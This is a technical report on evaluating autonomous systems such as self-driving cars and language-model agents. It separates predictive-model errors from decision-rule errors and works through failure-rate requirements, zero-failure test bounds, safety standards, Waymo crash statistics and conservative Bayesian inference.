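# How to evaluate the reliability of autonomous systems by separating model quality from action selection

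## Two ways an autonomous system can fail

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, robots that plan their own movements, and software agents built on a language model (such as GPT or Claude) that repair code or deal with customers. Each of these systems has to assess its situation, predict what each available action would lead to, and choose an action on that basis.

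The predictive model represents the present situation and forecasts what each action would lead to. The decision rule uses that output to choose an action. It may be a planner, a search procedure, a learned policy or just a threshold. Researchers often call the predictive model a "world model", though they also use the phrase for other things, including video generators. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the model descriptive and the planner normative, because only the planner pursues an objective. It warns that treating the two as one obscures where a failure began.

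### Where the two parts sit

The boundary between the predictive model and the decision rule is easiest to find in a traditional self-driving car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) describes how engineers built these cars as a chain of separate subsystems for perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception finds and labels the objects around the car, and prediction forecasts where they will move. Together they make up the predictive model, and planning is the decision rule. Control only carries out the plan, so a worn brake is a fault in neither part. The same is true of a dirty lens, which affects the input to perception.

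Planning agents are divided in much the same way. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, has a learned model that predicts how a game would continue after a move and a search procedure that compares the predicted continuations. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) studies a simpler planner that works from images. Its model predicts the state 25 steps after each candidate action, and the planner takes the action whose predicted state is closest to the goal.

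Prediction and action selection are harder to separate in language-model agents, because one network usually does both. In a customer-service agent, the predictive model works out from the conversation and the records whether the rules permit a refund, and forms any expectation of what a refund would change. The decision rule chooses whether to pay, refuse or ask for a receipt. Some designs do separate the two. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, cite Reasoning via Planning, in which the language model predicts the next state of a puzzle and a conventional search algorithm compares the plans. They also cite Tree of Thoughts, in which the language model generates and rates partial solutions, and the forecast stays implicit in the rating.

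### Reliability, capability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and evaluators usually report it as an average or a best score. Reliability is how consistently the system performs its task without unacceptable failure, under stated conditions and over a stated amount of use. An agent that scores 80% may solve the same 80% of tasks on every run, or it may have an 80% chance of solving each task. In the first case, a user can avoid failures by keeping the hard tasks away from the agent, but in the second case this doesn't work because the agent may fail at any task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable for this kind of reason, and that a modest one can be very reliable within its limits. They divide reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness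 to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety.

They define safety narrowly, as a bound on how severe failures get. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column for Communications of the ACM, goes further, arguing that reliability and safety are different properties that sometimes conflict. Her example is a gun, which works equally reliably in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall. It seems best to keep the two terms separate, as she does, because a system can repeat a harmful action with perfect consistency.

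### A car that must decide whether to brake

An invented example shows how the model and action selection can fail separately. A car's sensors detect an object ahead that may be a pedestrian, and the car can brake or drive on. Needless braking has a loss of 1, in arbitrary units, and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 100. For simplicity, the example assumes that braking always prevents the collision and that braking for a pedestrian has no loss.

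If the probability of a pedestrian is p, braking has an expected cost of 1 − p and driving on has an expected cost of 100p. Braking has the lower expected cost when 1 − p < 100p, or p > 1/101, which is about 1%. Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost is the standard rule of decision theory, which Elkan set out for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

The correct threshold therefore depends on the costs. If a missed pedestrian costs β times as much as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/(1 + β). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reaches the same formula for deciding whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal sequence of offers or route it outside. There, wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence has a cost of 0.5 and the opposite error has a cost of 1, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*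 (2025) shows that a threshold of 50% is optimal when the two errors cost the same. Using it in the braking example would mean giving a missed pedestrian the same weight as a needless stop.

Suppose the true probability for an object, given everything the sensors can detect, is 10%. One car has a sound predictive model that outputs 10%, but its decision rule brakes only above 50%, so it drives on. Another car has the correct threshold of 1/101, but its faulty model outputs 0.1%, so it also drives on. The table compares these two cars with one that has no fault and one in which two faults happen to cancel out.

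| Car | Forecast | Brakes above | Action | Expected cost | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10% | 1/101 | brakes | 0.9 | nothing |
| Wrong threshold | 10% | 50% | drives on | 10 | the decision rule |
| Wrong forecast | 0.1% | 1/101 | drives on | 10 | the predictive model |
| Two faults that cancel | 60% | 50% | brakes | 0.9 | both parts |

Regret is the gap between the result obtained and the result of the best available policy. On this evidence the best policy is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.9, so the car with the wrong threshold and the car with the wrong forecast each have an expected regret of 9.1 per object. The repair for one would not fix the other. Retraining the model in the car with the 50% threshold would leave its forecast at 10%, which is already correct. Lowering the other car's threshold until it brakes at 0.1% would make it brake for this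 object, but it would also brake for every object whose probability really is 0.1%, with an expected loss of about 1 each time instead of 0.1.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes an incorrect model, which conflicts with the facts, from an incomplete one, which agrees with them but holds too little information for good decisions. A forecast of 10% can be correct but incomplete. A better camera might separate the one pedestrian from the nine paper bags, so that the forecasts came out near 100% or near 0%, and then a 50% threshold would do no harm. An engineer who completes the model may see the collisions stop and never learn that the threshold was wrong.

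### What a score on final actions leaves out

Suppose the evaluator has only a record of what each car did at a thousand such objects, about a hundred of which turned out to be pedestrians. The car with the wrong threshold and the car with the wrong forecast both drove on every time, so their records are identical. In hindsight, driving on was correct about 900 times, which gives each faulty car an accuracy of about 90%. The faultless car braked every time, so its accuracy is about 10%. Accuracy ranks the best car last because it weights every error equally, however harmful. Adding up the harm from each error ranks the faultless car first, with a total of about 900 against 10,000 for each faulty car, but neither measure distinguishes the two faults.

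Sparrow and colleagues point out that when a machine perceives, reasons and selects, a wrong response does not show which step went wrong, and finding out takes additional information from inside the system. In the braking example, the evaluator needs the forecasts themselves, and enough of them. One pedestrian behind a forecast of 0.1% is very little evidence of a bad model, because such a forecast should be wrong once in a thousand times, but a hundred pedestrians behind a thousand such forecasts are strong evidence. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an evaluator who can only observe the system may be unable to divide the loss between the model and action selection, however many episodes they observe, since the model's errors may concern actions that the system never tried.

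Good outcomes are just as hard to interpret. The simplest reason is luck, since nine times in ten the object was a paper bag and driving on did no damage. Errors can also cancel. The car in the last row of the table brakes, but it would not if an engineer corrected only its inflated forecast. And many errors don't change which action is chosen. Yang and colleagues give the example of two actions whose true values are 80 and 100. A model that values the better action at 200 still leads to the right choice, while a model that values it at 70 is closer to the truth but leads to the wrong one.

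Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, measured how often models choose the correct action in agent tasks despite misreading the situation. They tested models that score a list of possible next actions, and asked each one separately about the facts of the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. The six most accurate models still chose the correct action in 62–70% of the situations where they got at least one fact wrong. Some of those facts may have been irrelevant to the choice, so the figure doesn't show that the models were guessing, but it does show that a correct action is weak evidence of a correct reading of the situation.

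An evaluator also can't safely assume which part is more likely to be at fault. Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly forty years, holds that a controller's unsafe actions most often come from an incorrect model of the process it controls, as when a driver doesn't see a pedestrian. Li and colleagues found the opposite in their better systems, where most wrong actions came after the system had correctly read the facts it was asked about.

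### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The test method also affects which faults can appear. An open-loop test scores a system's outputs on fixed recordings, whereas in a closed-loop test the system's actions change what comes next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that driving is closed-loop, since every scene a driver meets follows from what the driver did before, including any errors. Most closed-loop testing of cars takes place in simulators for safety.

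Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, and they suit the predictive model fairly well because the recording contains what happened next. They are much weaker evidence about action selection. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery from a mistake. Guan and colleagues add that a common open-loop score, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, penalises a different path even when it is just as safe. Intermediate tests such as NAVSIM score planned paths on real recordings for safety and progress, but the surrounding traffic does not react. Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic before making a strong claim.

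On a recording, the model receives the views that a competent human driver had, whereas in a closed loop its views depend on the system's own decision rule. The car with the 50% threshold brakes late or not at all, so it approaches objects faster and gets closer to them than the human drivers in its training data did. Its forecasts may be poor in these situations even if they were excellent on the recordings. A bad decision rule can therefore cause bad forecasts, and an evaluator who looked only at the last second before a collision would probably blame the model.

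### Where to draw the border

The evaluator largely chooses where the model ends and action selection begins. Even in a modular car, perception involves decisions. Sparrow and colleagues note that the system must decide whether a sensor signal indicates an object and, if so, what kind. Suppose the perception software applies the 50% threshold and deletes every object that falls below it before the planner receives the data. An evaluator could call this a faulty model, because the planner's picture of the road is incomplete, or a faulty decision rule inside the perception software. Either description works if the evaluator chooses it before testing and keeps to it.

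Two papers from November 2026 separate model quality from action selection differently for the same kind of planner, one that picks the candidate whose forecast is nearest the goal. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* counts the measure of nearness as part of the model, and defines model error as the failure that no planner could avoid with the same model, measure and computing budget. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* separates the measure from the forecast. It replaces the forecasts with the true futures, and if the planner still picks badly, it classifies the result as a failure of the objective. A planner with perfect forecasts and a poor measure of nearness would therefore have a model error under the first definition but no prediction failure under the second. The papers' percentages can't be compared without first checking how each paper defines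 its categories of failure.

Systems that learn end to end, from sensor input to action, may have no boundary between the model and action selection. Many such driving systems do keep internal maps and forecasts, as Guan and colleagues stress, but training shapes those together with the planner. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows that predicting an outcome and choosing an action can be two uses of a single learned distribution over actions and observations. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent with low enough regret on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and gives a procedure for extracting one from the agent's choices. This could help an evaluator examine the system's forecasts, but it doesn't supply a component that an engineer can remove and replace,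 so the evaluator has to separate the parts by experiment.

Evaluation starts with a written requirement that states how often the system may fail, under what conditions, and how much testing would be enough to show that the system meets that limit. When failures occur, the evaluator traces them to the predictive model, the decision rule or their interaction, by correcting one part at a time or by asking about the facts separately from the action. The evaluator then determines when a decision should rely on the forecast at all, and what reliability claim the scores can support. After deployment, the evaluator diagnoses new failures in the same way and checks that each repair fixed the part at fault.

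## Setting the required failure rate and the amount of testing

A reliability requirement has to be specific enough for a test to show that a system fails it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions under which the claim holds) and documented evidence. The evaluator writes down the task, the operating conditions, the unit of exposure, what counts as a failure, the tolerated failure rate and the statistical confidence. The table lists these for two examples from the previous section, with invented limits.

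| Element | Refund agent | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Task | decide customers' refund requests | avoid hitting pedestrians |
| Operating conditions | orders under $500, current refund rules | city streets with limits up to 30 mph |
| Unit of exposure | one request | one mile |
| Failure that counts | paying a refund that the rules forbid | a collision that injures a pedestrian |
| Tolerated rate | 1 in 1,000 requests | 1 in 10 million miles |
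| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

Defining failure probably takes the most care. Pan and colleagues include unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that pays a correct refund after opening a record it had no permission to read has still failed. They count it as a success when a system recognizes that it has too little information and passes the case to a person. The evaluation therefore also needs a limit on how often the system does this, because an agent that passed every request to a person would never pay a forbidden refund.

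Both rates in a comparison must use the same units. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, illustrates this using national figures for 2022. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts each of its vehicles in a crash has to compare its rate with the higher figure.

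The tolerated rate needs a justification too. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose borrowing the principle from existing regulation that a new system should be at least as safe overall as the people or machines it replaces. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in its cities have a crash that injures a pedestrian about once in 2.9 million miles, so the limit in the table is a little under a third of the human rate.

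Requirements like these are difficult to write for autonomous behaviour. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes them as often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable, although requirements for hardware, power and communications are manageable. One reason is that nobody can list every situation in advance. IDA, a research institute that advises the US military, concludes that ordinary testing cannot cover every context in which an autonomous system may have to decide. In *Reliability-Aware Requirements Development for Autonomy Software*, Lindvall, Diep and colleagues (2022) estimate the risk of a wrong choice for each decision the software can make, then simulate the circumstances most likely to cause one. They demonstrate the method on a hypothetical rover planning its path. The method is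 good for finding weak points, but the share of failures in deliberately difficult scenarios is not a failure rate for normal use. Dong and colleagues likewise distinguish tests that look for faults from tests that estimate reliability, which have to sample situations in the proportions the system will meet them in use.

An evaluator can assess the predictive model and the decision rule separately by dividing the failure limit between them. For the refund agent, the evaluator might claim that in at most 1 in 2,000 requests the agent misjudges whether the rules permit a refund, and that in at most another 1 in 2,000 it judges correctly but pays a forbidden refund anyway. Every forbidden payment falls under one of these claims, so if both hold, the agent meets the overall limit of 1 in 1,000. Adding the two rates is valid even if the two parts don't fail independently, whereas multiplying the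 failure rates of separate parts requires independence.

### Standards that set a number

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. The training company Sofema Aviation (2024) gives the European limit for large aeroplanes as an average probability of 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion flight hours, for each catastrophic failure condition. Less severe conditions may be more frequent, and a companion article by Sofema Aviation (2024) gives the scale: "probable" is more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, "remote" is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, "extremely remote" is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, and "extremely improbable" is 10⁻⁹ or less. US practice uses the same figure for catastrophic conditions. The current US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to comply and does not have the force of law.

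The figure of one per billion flight hours comes from accident records. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, airlines and other operators had about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s. Regulators attributed about a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, to aircraft systems, and set a target of less than one per 10 million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. One per billion hours is therefore the limit for a single failure condition, and the limit for all the aircraft's systems together is a hundred times higher.

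Aviation also doesn't rely on the number alone. Designers have to assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and show that no such failure would be catastrophic. For mistakes in software, regulators accept evidence of a disciplined development process, because a programming error has no wear-out rate to measure. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because evacuations vary too much for the agency to define scenarios for calculating a probability. It accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. Defining such scenarios is also difficult for a self-driving car or a software agent that works among people.

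IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and its publisher, the IEC, distinguishes functions that operate rarely, often and continuously. For a function that operates at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is on the probability that it fails when needed. The manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists the bands for this probability. For functions that operate more often or continuously, the limit is on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives the same hourly bands for levels 1 to 3 under the related machinery standard.

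| Level | Failures per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Evaluators shouldn't confuse a failure rate per demand with a failure rate per unit of time. At one failure per 10,000 demands, a shutdown system that operates once a year would fail on average once in 10,000 years, while a refund agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail on average once every ten days.

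Pilz describes the hourly figures as limits on dangerous failures caused by random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. They don't cover faults like the 50% braking threshold in the previous section, which is in every copy of the car from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering circumstances occur. A car with electronics that never fail could meet SIL 4 for hardware and still drive into pedestrians because of that threshold.

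### Standards that require an argument

ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, classifies each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it, then assigns an integrity level from A to D. At level D, the hardware target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random failures per hour. The standard sets no such rate for software and instead prescribes methods of design, review and testing. It addresses malfunctions, in which a part does not behave as specified.

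ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works exactly as specified but the specification or the technology isn't good enough. If engineers intended a braking threshold of 1/101 and a programming error made it 50%, ISO 26262 applies. ISO 21448 applies if they chose 50% deliberately, or if the camera and neural network miss pedestrians at dusk even though no component has broken. Developers have to identify hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and reduce the risk from both. They set their own acceptance criterion and have to justify it. The standard separately covers how to verify sensing, the planning algorithm, actuation and the complete system, which comes close to separating model quality from action selection.

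UL 4600, first published in 2020, is organised around the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. It does not set a required test mileage or a pass mark. Developers have to address sensing, perception, prediction and planning as separate topics, and explain any hazard they leave out. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the two ISO standards to AI components in vehicles. It requires an argument that each component meets its safety requirements, including evidence about the training and test data. It lets the developer set the numerical targets.

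The Department of Defense guidebook describes an autonomous system as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Observing turns sensor signals into data, and orienting interprets the data with a world model, so both contribute to what this report calls the predictive model's output. Deciding is action selection. The guidebook calls for testing each stage, because a fault in one can spread to the others. It also warns that a system may fail even when all its components work, and that tests with ideal inputs overestimate performance. A planner that chooses well from perfect forecasts may choose badly from the delayed and noisy forecasts it will receive in operation.

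| Document | Numerical limit | Treats decision-making separately from sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation rules | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic condition | no |
| IEC 61508 | bands per demand or per hour | no |
| ISO 26262 | for random hardware failures only | no |
| ISO 21448 | the developer sets and justifies one | yes |
| UL 4600 | none, requires a safety case | yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | the developer sets and justifies one | by AI component |
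| Department of Defense guidebook | none, recommends an assurance argument | yes |

Most of the documents that set a fixed limit on the failure rate predate learned components, and those that separate planning from sensing don't specify one. The developer of an autonomous system therefore has to choose and justify a limit, then find out whether any practical amount of testing could show that the system meets it.

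### How many trials without a failure are enough

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the refund agent has to handle about 3,000 requests without paying a forbidden refund (2,995 by the exact formula). If its true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, it would have at most a 5% chance of doing so. The part-by-part version of the requirement requires more testing, because each claim has a limit of 1 in 2,000. For both claims to hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator can test each at 97.5%, which raises the multiplier from 3 to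 about 3.7. Each claim then needs about 7,400 failure-free requests.

By the same arithmetic, the aviation target of at most one failure per billion hours is impractical to verify by testing, since it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation. The two columns of IEC 61508 also require very different amounts of testing. The upper limit for SIL 4 is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which takes 30,000 failure-free simulated demands to verify, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which takes 300 million failure-free hours.

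Each failure during the test increases the number of requests needed to support a given failure rate. With one failure allowed, the limit is the value m = np at which the chance of zero or one failure is 5%, so e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05 and m ≈ 4.7. This value rises to 6.3 with two failures and 7.8 with three. If an agent makes one forbidden payment in 3,000 requests, the test therefore supports only a rate below 4.7/3,000, or about 1 in 630. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 requests in total, with no second failure.

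Good systems can fail these tests too. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 requests. If the evaluator instead plans for 4,700 requests and allows one failure, the agent's chance of failing the test falls to about 8%. The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance, because someone who extends the test after each failure and stops as soon as the results are good enough will accept bad systems more than 5% of the time.

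The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and representative. A test of 3,000 requests might consist of 30 basic cases, each reworded a hundred times. If the agent treats all versions of a case alike, the test amounts to about 30 independent trials, and passing them all supports an upper bound of only 1 in 10 on the failure rate. Pan and colleagues note that failures in field records often cluster more than simple counting models assume, and they recommend widening the uncertainty to account for this.

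### What fleet mileage can show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The US road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate was similar to the human one. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would make the required distance without a death roughly 215 to 270 million miles.

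In 2016 those distances showed that road testing alone could not establish safety before deployment. Companies deployed anyway, in limited areas, and one fleet has now covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes their crash rates next to a human benchmark:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
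|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of roads where the fleet operated and excludes freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. For injuries of any severity, the benchmark includes an adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that human drivers never report. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such adjustment, which if anything makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

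The evidence on serious injuries is strong for the fleet as a whole. The percentages imply about 3 such crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. With three failures the multiplier is 7.8, so the upper limit is about 0.03 per million miles, far below 0.21. In individual cities the picture varies. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because there were no serious-injury crashes in any of them, and the zero-failure bound shows how different those three results are:

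| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence of a rate lower than the human one, but the Atlanta record is compatible with a higher rate. Austin is borderline. Waymo uses a two-sided 95% interval, whose multiplier for zero failures is 3.7. With that interval, the limit for Austin rises to about 0.18 and the advantage is no longer statistically significant. Some zeros may also change, because Waymo lists a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

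Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a significant result. A rough calculation supports this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison from the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas it studied, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would average about three, but a fleet no safer than humans would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so only zero or one fatal crashes would be clear evidence of an improvement.

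Teoh and colleagues also had to sort crash reports before they could compare automated cars fairly with human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact to the federal regulator, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. The researchers read the reports and identified the crashes for which a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police. These made up 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate of 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, a fleet no safer than people would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over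 the same distance.

For crashes with injuries, their figures are 0.28 against 1.49, while Waymo's are 0.67 against 3.77. The two analyses use different periods and definitions. Both rates are more than twice as high in Waymo's analysis, but the reductions are almost the same, at 81% and 82%. This agreement between two methods is more persuasive than either figure alone, though both depend on mileage that Waymo supplied.

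Several limits remain. About half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large. Teoh and colleagues found no advantage in Austin, where the sample was small, and caution that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies. They add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a system "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

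Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, those companies do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for automated and human drivers. This covers every company that files reports, but it gives no rates, and the mix would stay the same if a company halved its crashes of every type.

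Crash rates measure only final outcomes, so they can support claims about the whole car on the roads where it drove, but not about its forecasts or its braking rule.

### The limit on testing, and a Bayesian reply

In a 1993 paper, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish that software meets targets like one failure per billion hours. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 34 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. They also rejected projections from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, because these extend a trend far beyond the data. Two redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but showing that they are independent to that degree takes as much testing as verifying the original target. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson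 had already found that programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Simulation can speed up testing, but it doesn't remove the limit on what testing can show. Ten thousand simulations running at ten times real speed would complete 3 billion simulated hours in about three and a half years. The result would then depend on the simulator reproducing events that happen once in a billion hours in their true proportions, and no one has observed enough of these events to check.

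The argument concerns only what testing can show by itself. A new version of a well-understood system also comes with other evidence, such as design reviews, component tests and its predecessor's record. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how probable each possible failure rate was before the test. Few assessors could defend such a distribution in detail, and one chosen for convenience can make the system look much more reliable than the evidence justifies.

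Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, requires much less. The assessor makes only a limited statement, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with it leads to the worst conclusion. Suppose that the required rate is p, and that the earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the true rate is no more than p/10. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at p/10 and the remaining 10% just above p, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

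0.9e^(−np/10) / (0.9e^(−np/10) + 0.1e^(−np)).

This reaches 95% when np is about 0.83. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the refund agent needs about 830 failure-free requests instead of 3,000. The saving depends entirely on how strong the prior evidence is. If the assessor were only 50% confident beforehand, the method would require about 3,270 requests, slightly more than the ordinary bound. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need no test, so a sceptic would do better to examine the prior evidence than the test.

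After one failure, no confidence remains, because the worst prior consistent with the assessor's statement now puts the favourable 90% at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. To get a useful answer, the assessor also has to state and defend a lower limit on the failure rate that the system could not plausibly beat.

A credible prior for a learned system has no obvious source. Dong and colleagues note that earlier work by some of them showed how to add knowledge about a car's components to road-test statistics, but not how to obtain that knowledge. They propose measuring it. Their method divides the possible inputs to a classifier into small regions, estimates how often the system will meet each region in use and how often the classifier is wrong within it, and combines these estimates into a probability of misclassification per random input. This probability is evidence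 about a component of the predictive model. The decision rule would need its own evidence before anyone could be 90% confident in the whole system.

The reply helps little with the most extreme targets. With the same 90% prior, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours still requires 830 million failure-free hours, or nearly 95,000 years. Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore still holds for these targets unless the prior evidence is already almost sufficient. For limits between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, which are more typical of what evaluators of software agents could hope to show, good prior evidence can make an otherwise impractical test feasible.

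### When old evidence stops counting

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the trials, but in practice developers keep changing it. The Department of Defense guidebook anticipates weekly or even daily updates, and Pan and colleagues say that evidence may no longer be valid after the model, prompt, tools or policy changes. They recommend documenting each change and retesting whatever it affects. If an agent can alter its own configuration, they would treat each change it keeps as a new version to qualify.

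Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. The company argues that splitting them would leave too few miles per release for a significant result, and that studies of earlier safety technologies also grouped different versions. The combined miles are reasonable evidence of how the service has affected road safety so far, but much weaker evidence about the latest release. Showing that a single release has a lower rate of serious injuries than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles would take about 14 million miles without such a crash, which a fleet driving 5 million miles a week could cover in three weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes, at the rate in the IIHS study, would take about 136 million miles, or half a year, and few releases last that long. Waymo therefore bases its claim that a new release is safe enough on a safety case made beforehand, and uses the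 crash data to check that process afterwards.

A change in conditions can invalidate a result even if the software stays the same. Suppose that the refund agent wrongly pays 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 50 disputed ones. If 1% of requests are disputed, its overall rate is about 0.7 in 1,000, which is within the limit. If a product recall raises the share to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 2.5 in 1,000, although the rate for each type of request is unchanged. Measuring a separate rate for each main type would let the evaluator recalculate the total when the mix changes, which a single overall score doesn't allow. Waymo's record is limited in a similar way, because it comes from cities without appreciable snow and provides little evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

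An evaluator who has kept the evidence for the two parts separate can sometimes reuse the evidence for one when the other changes. If engineers lower the car's braking threshold and leave the predictive model alone, the model's forecasts on recorded scenes will not change, so its open-loop results remain valid. The closed-loop results are no longer valid because the new threshold changes which views the model receives.

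## Dividing a loss between the predictive model and the decision rule

When a system misses its failure limit, the evaluator needs to know how much of the loss comes from the predictive model and how much from the decision rule. Zhu and colleagues divide the loss with one additional experiment, a form of oracle replacement. The evaluator runs the system as built, then gives the same decision rule the true world in place of its learned model and runs it again. Comparing the two scores with that of the best available policy gives three quantities:

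- R, the total regret = best score − score as built
- A, the loss that remains with a true model = best score − score with the true model
- W, the effect of the model's error = score with the true model − score as built

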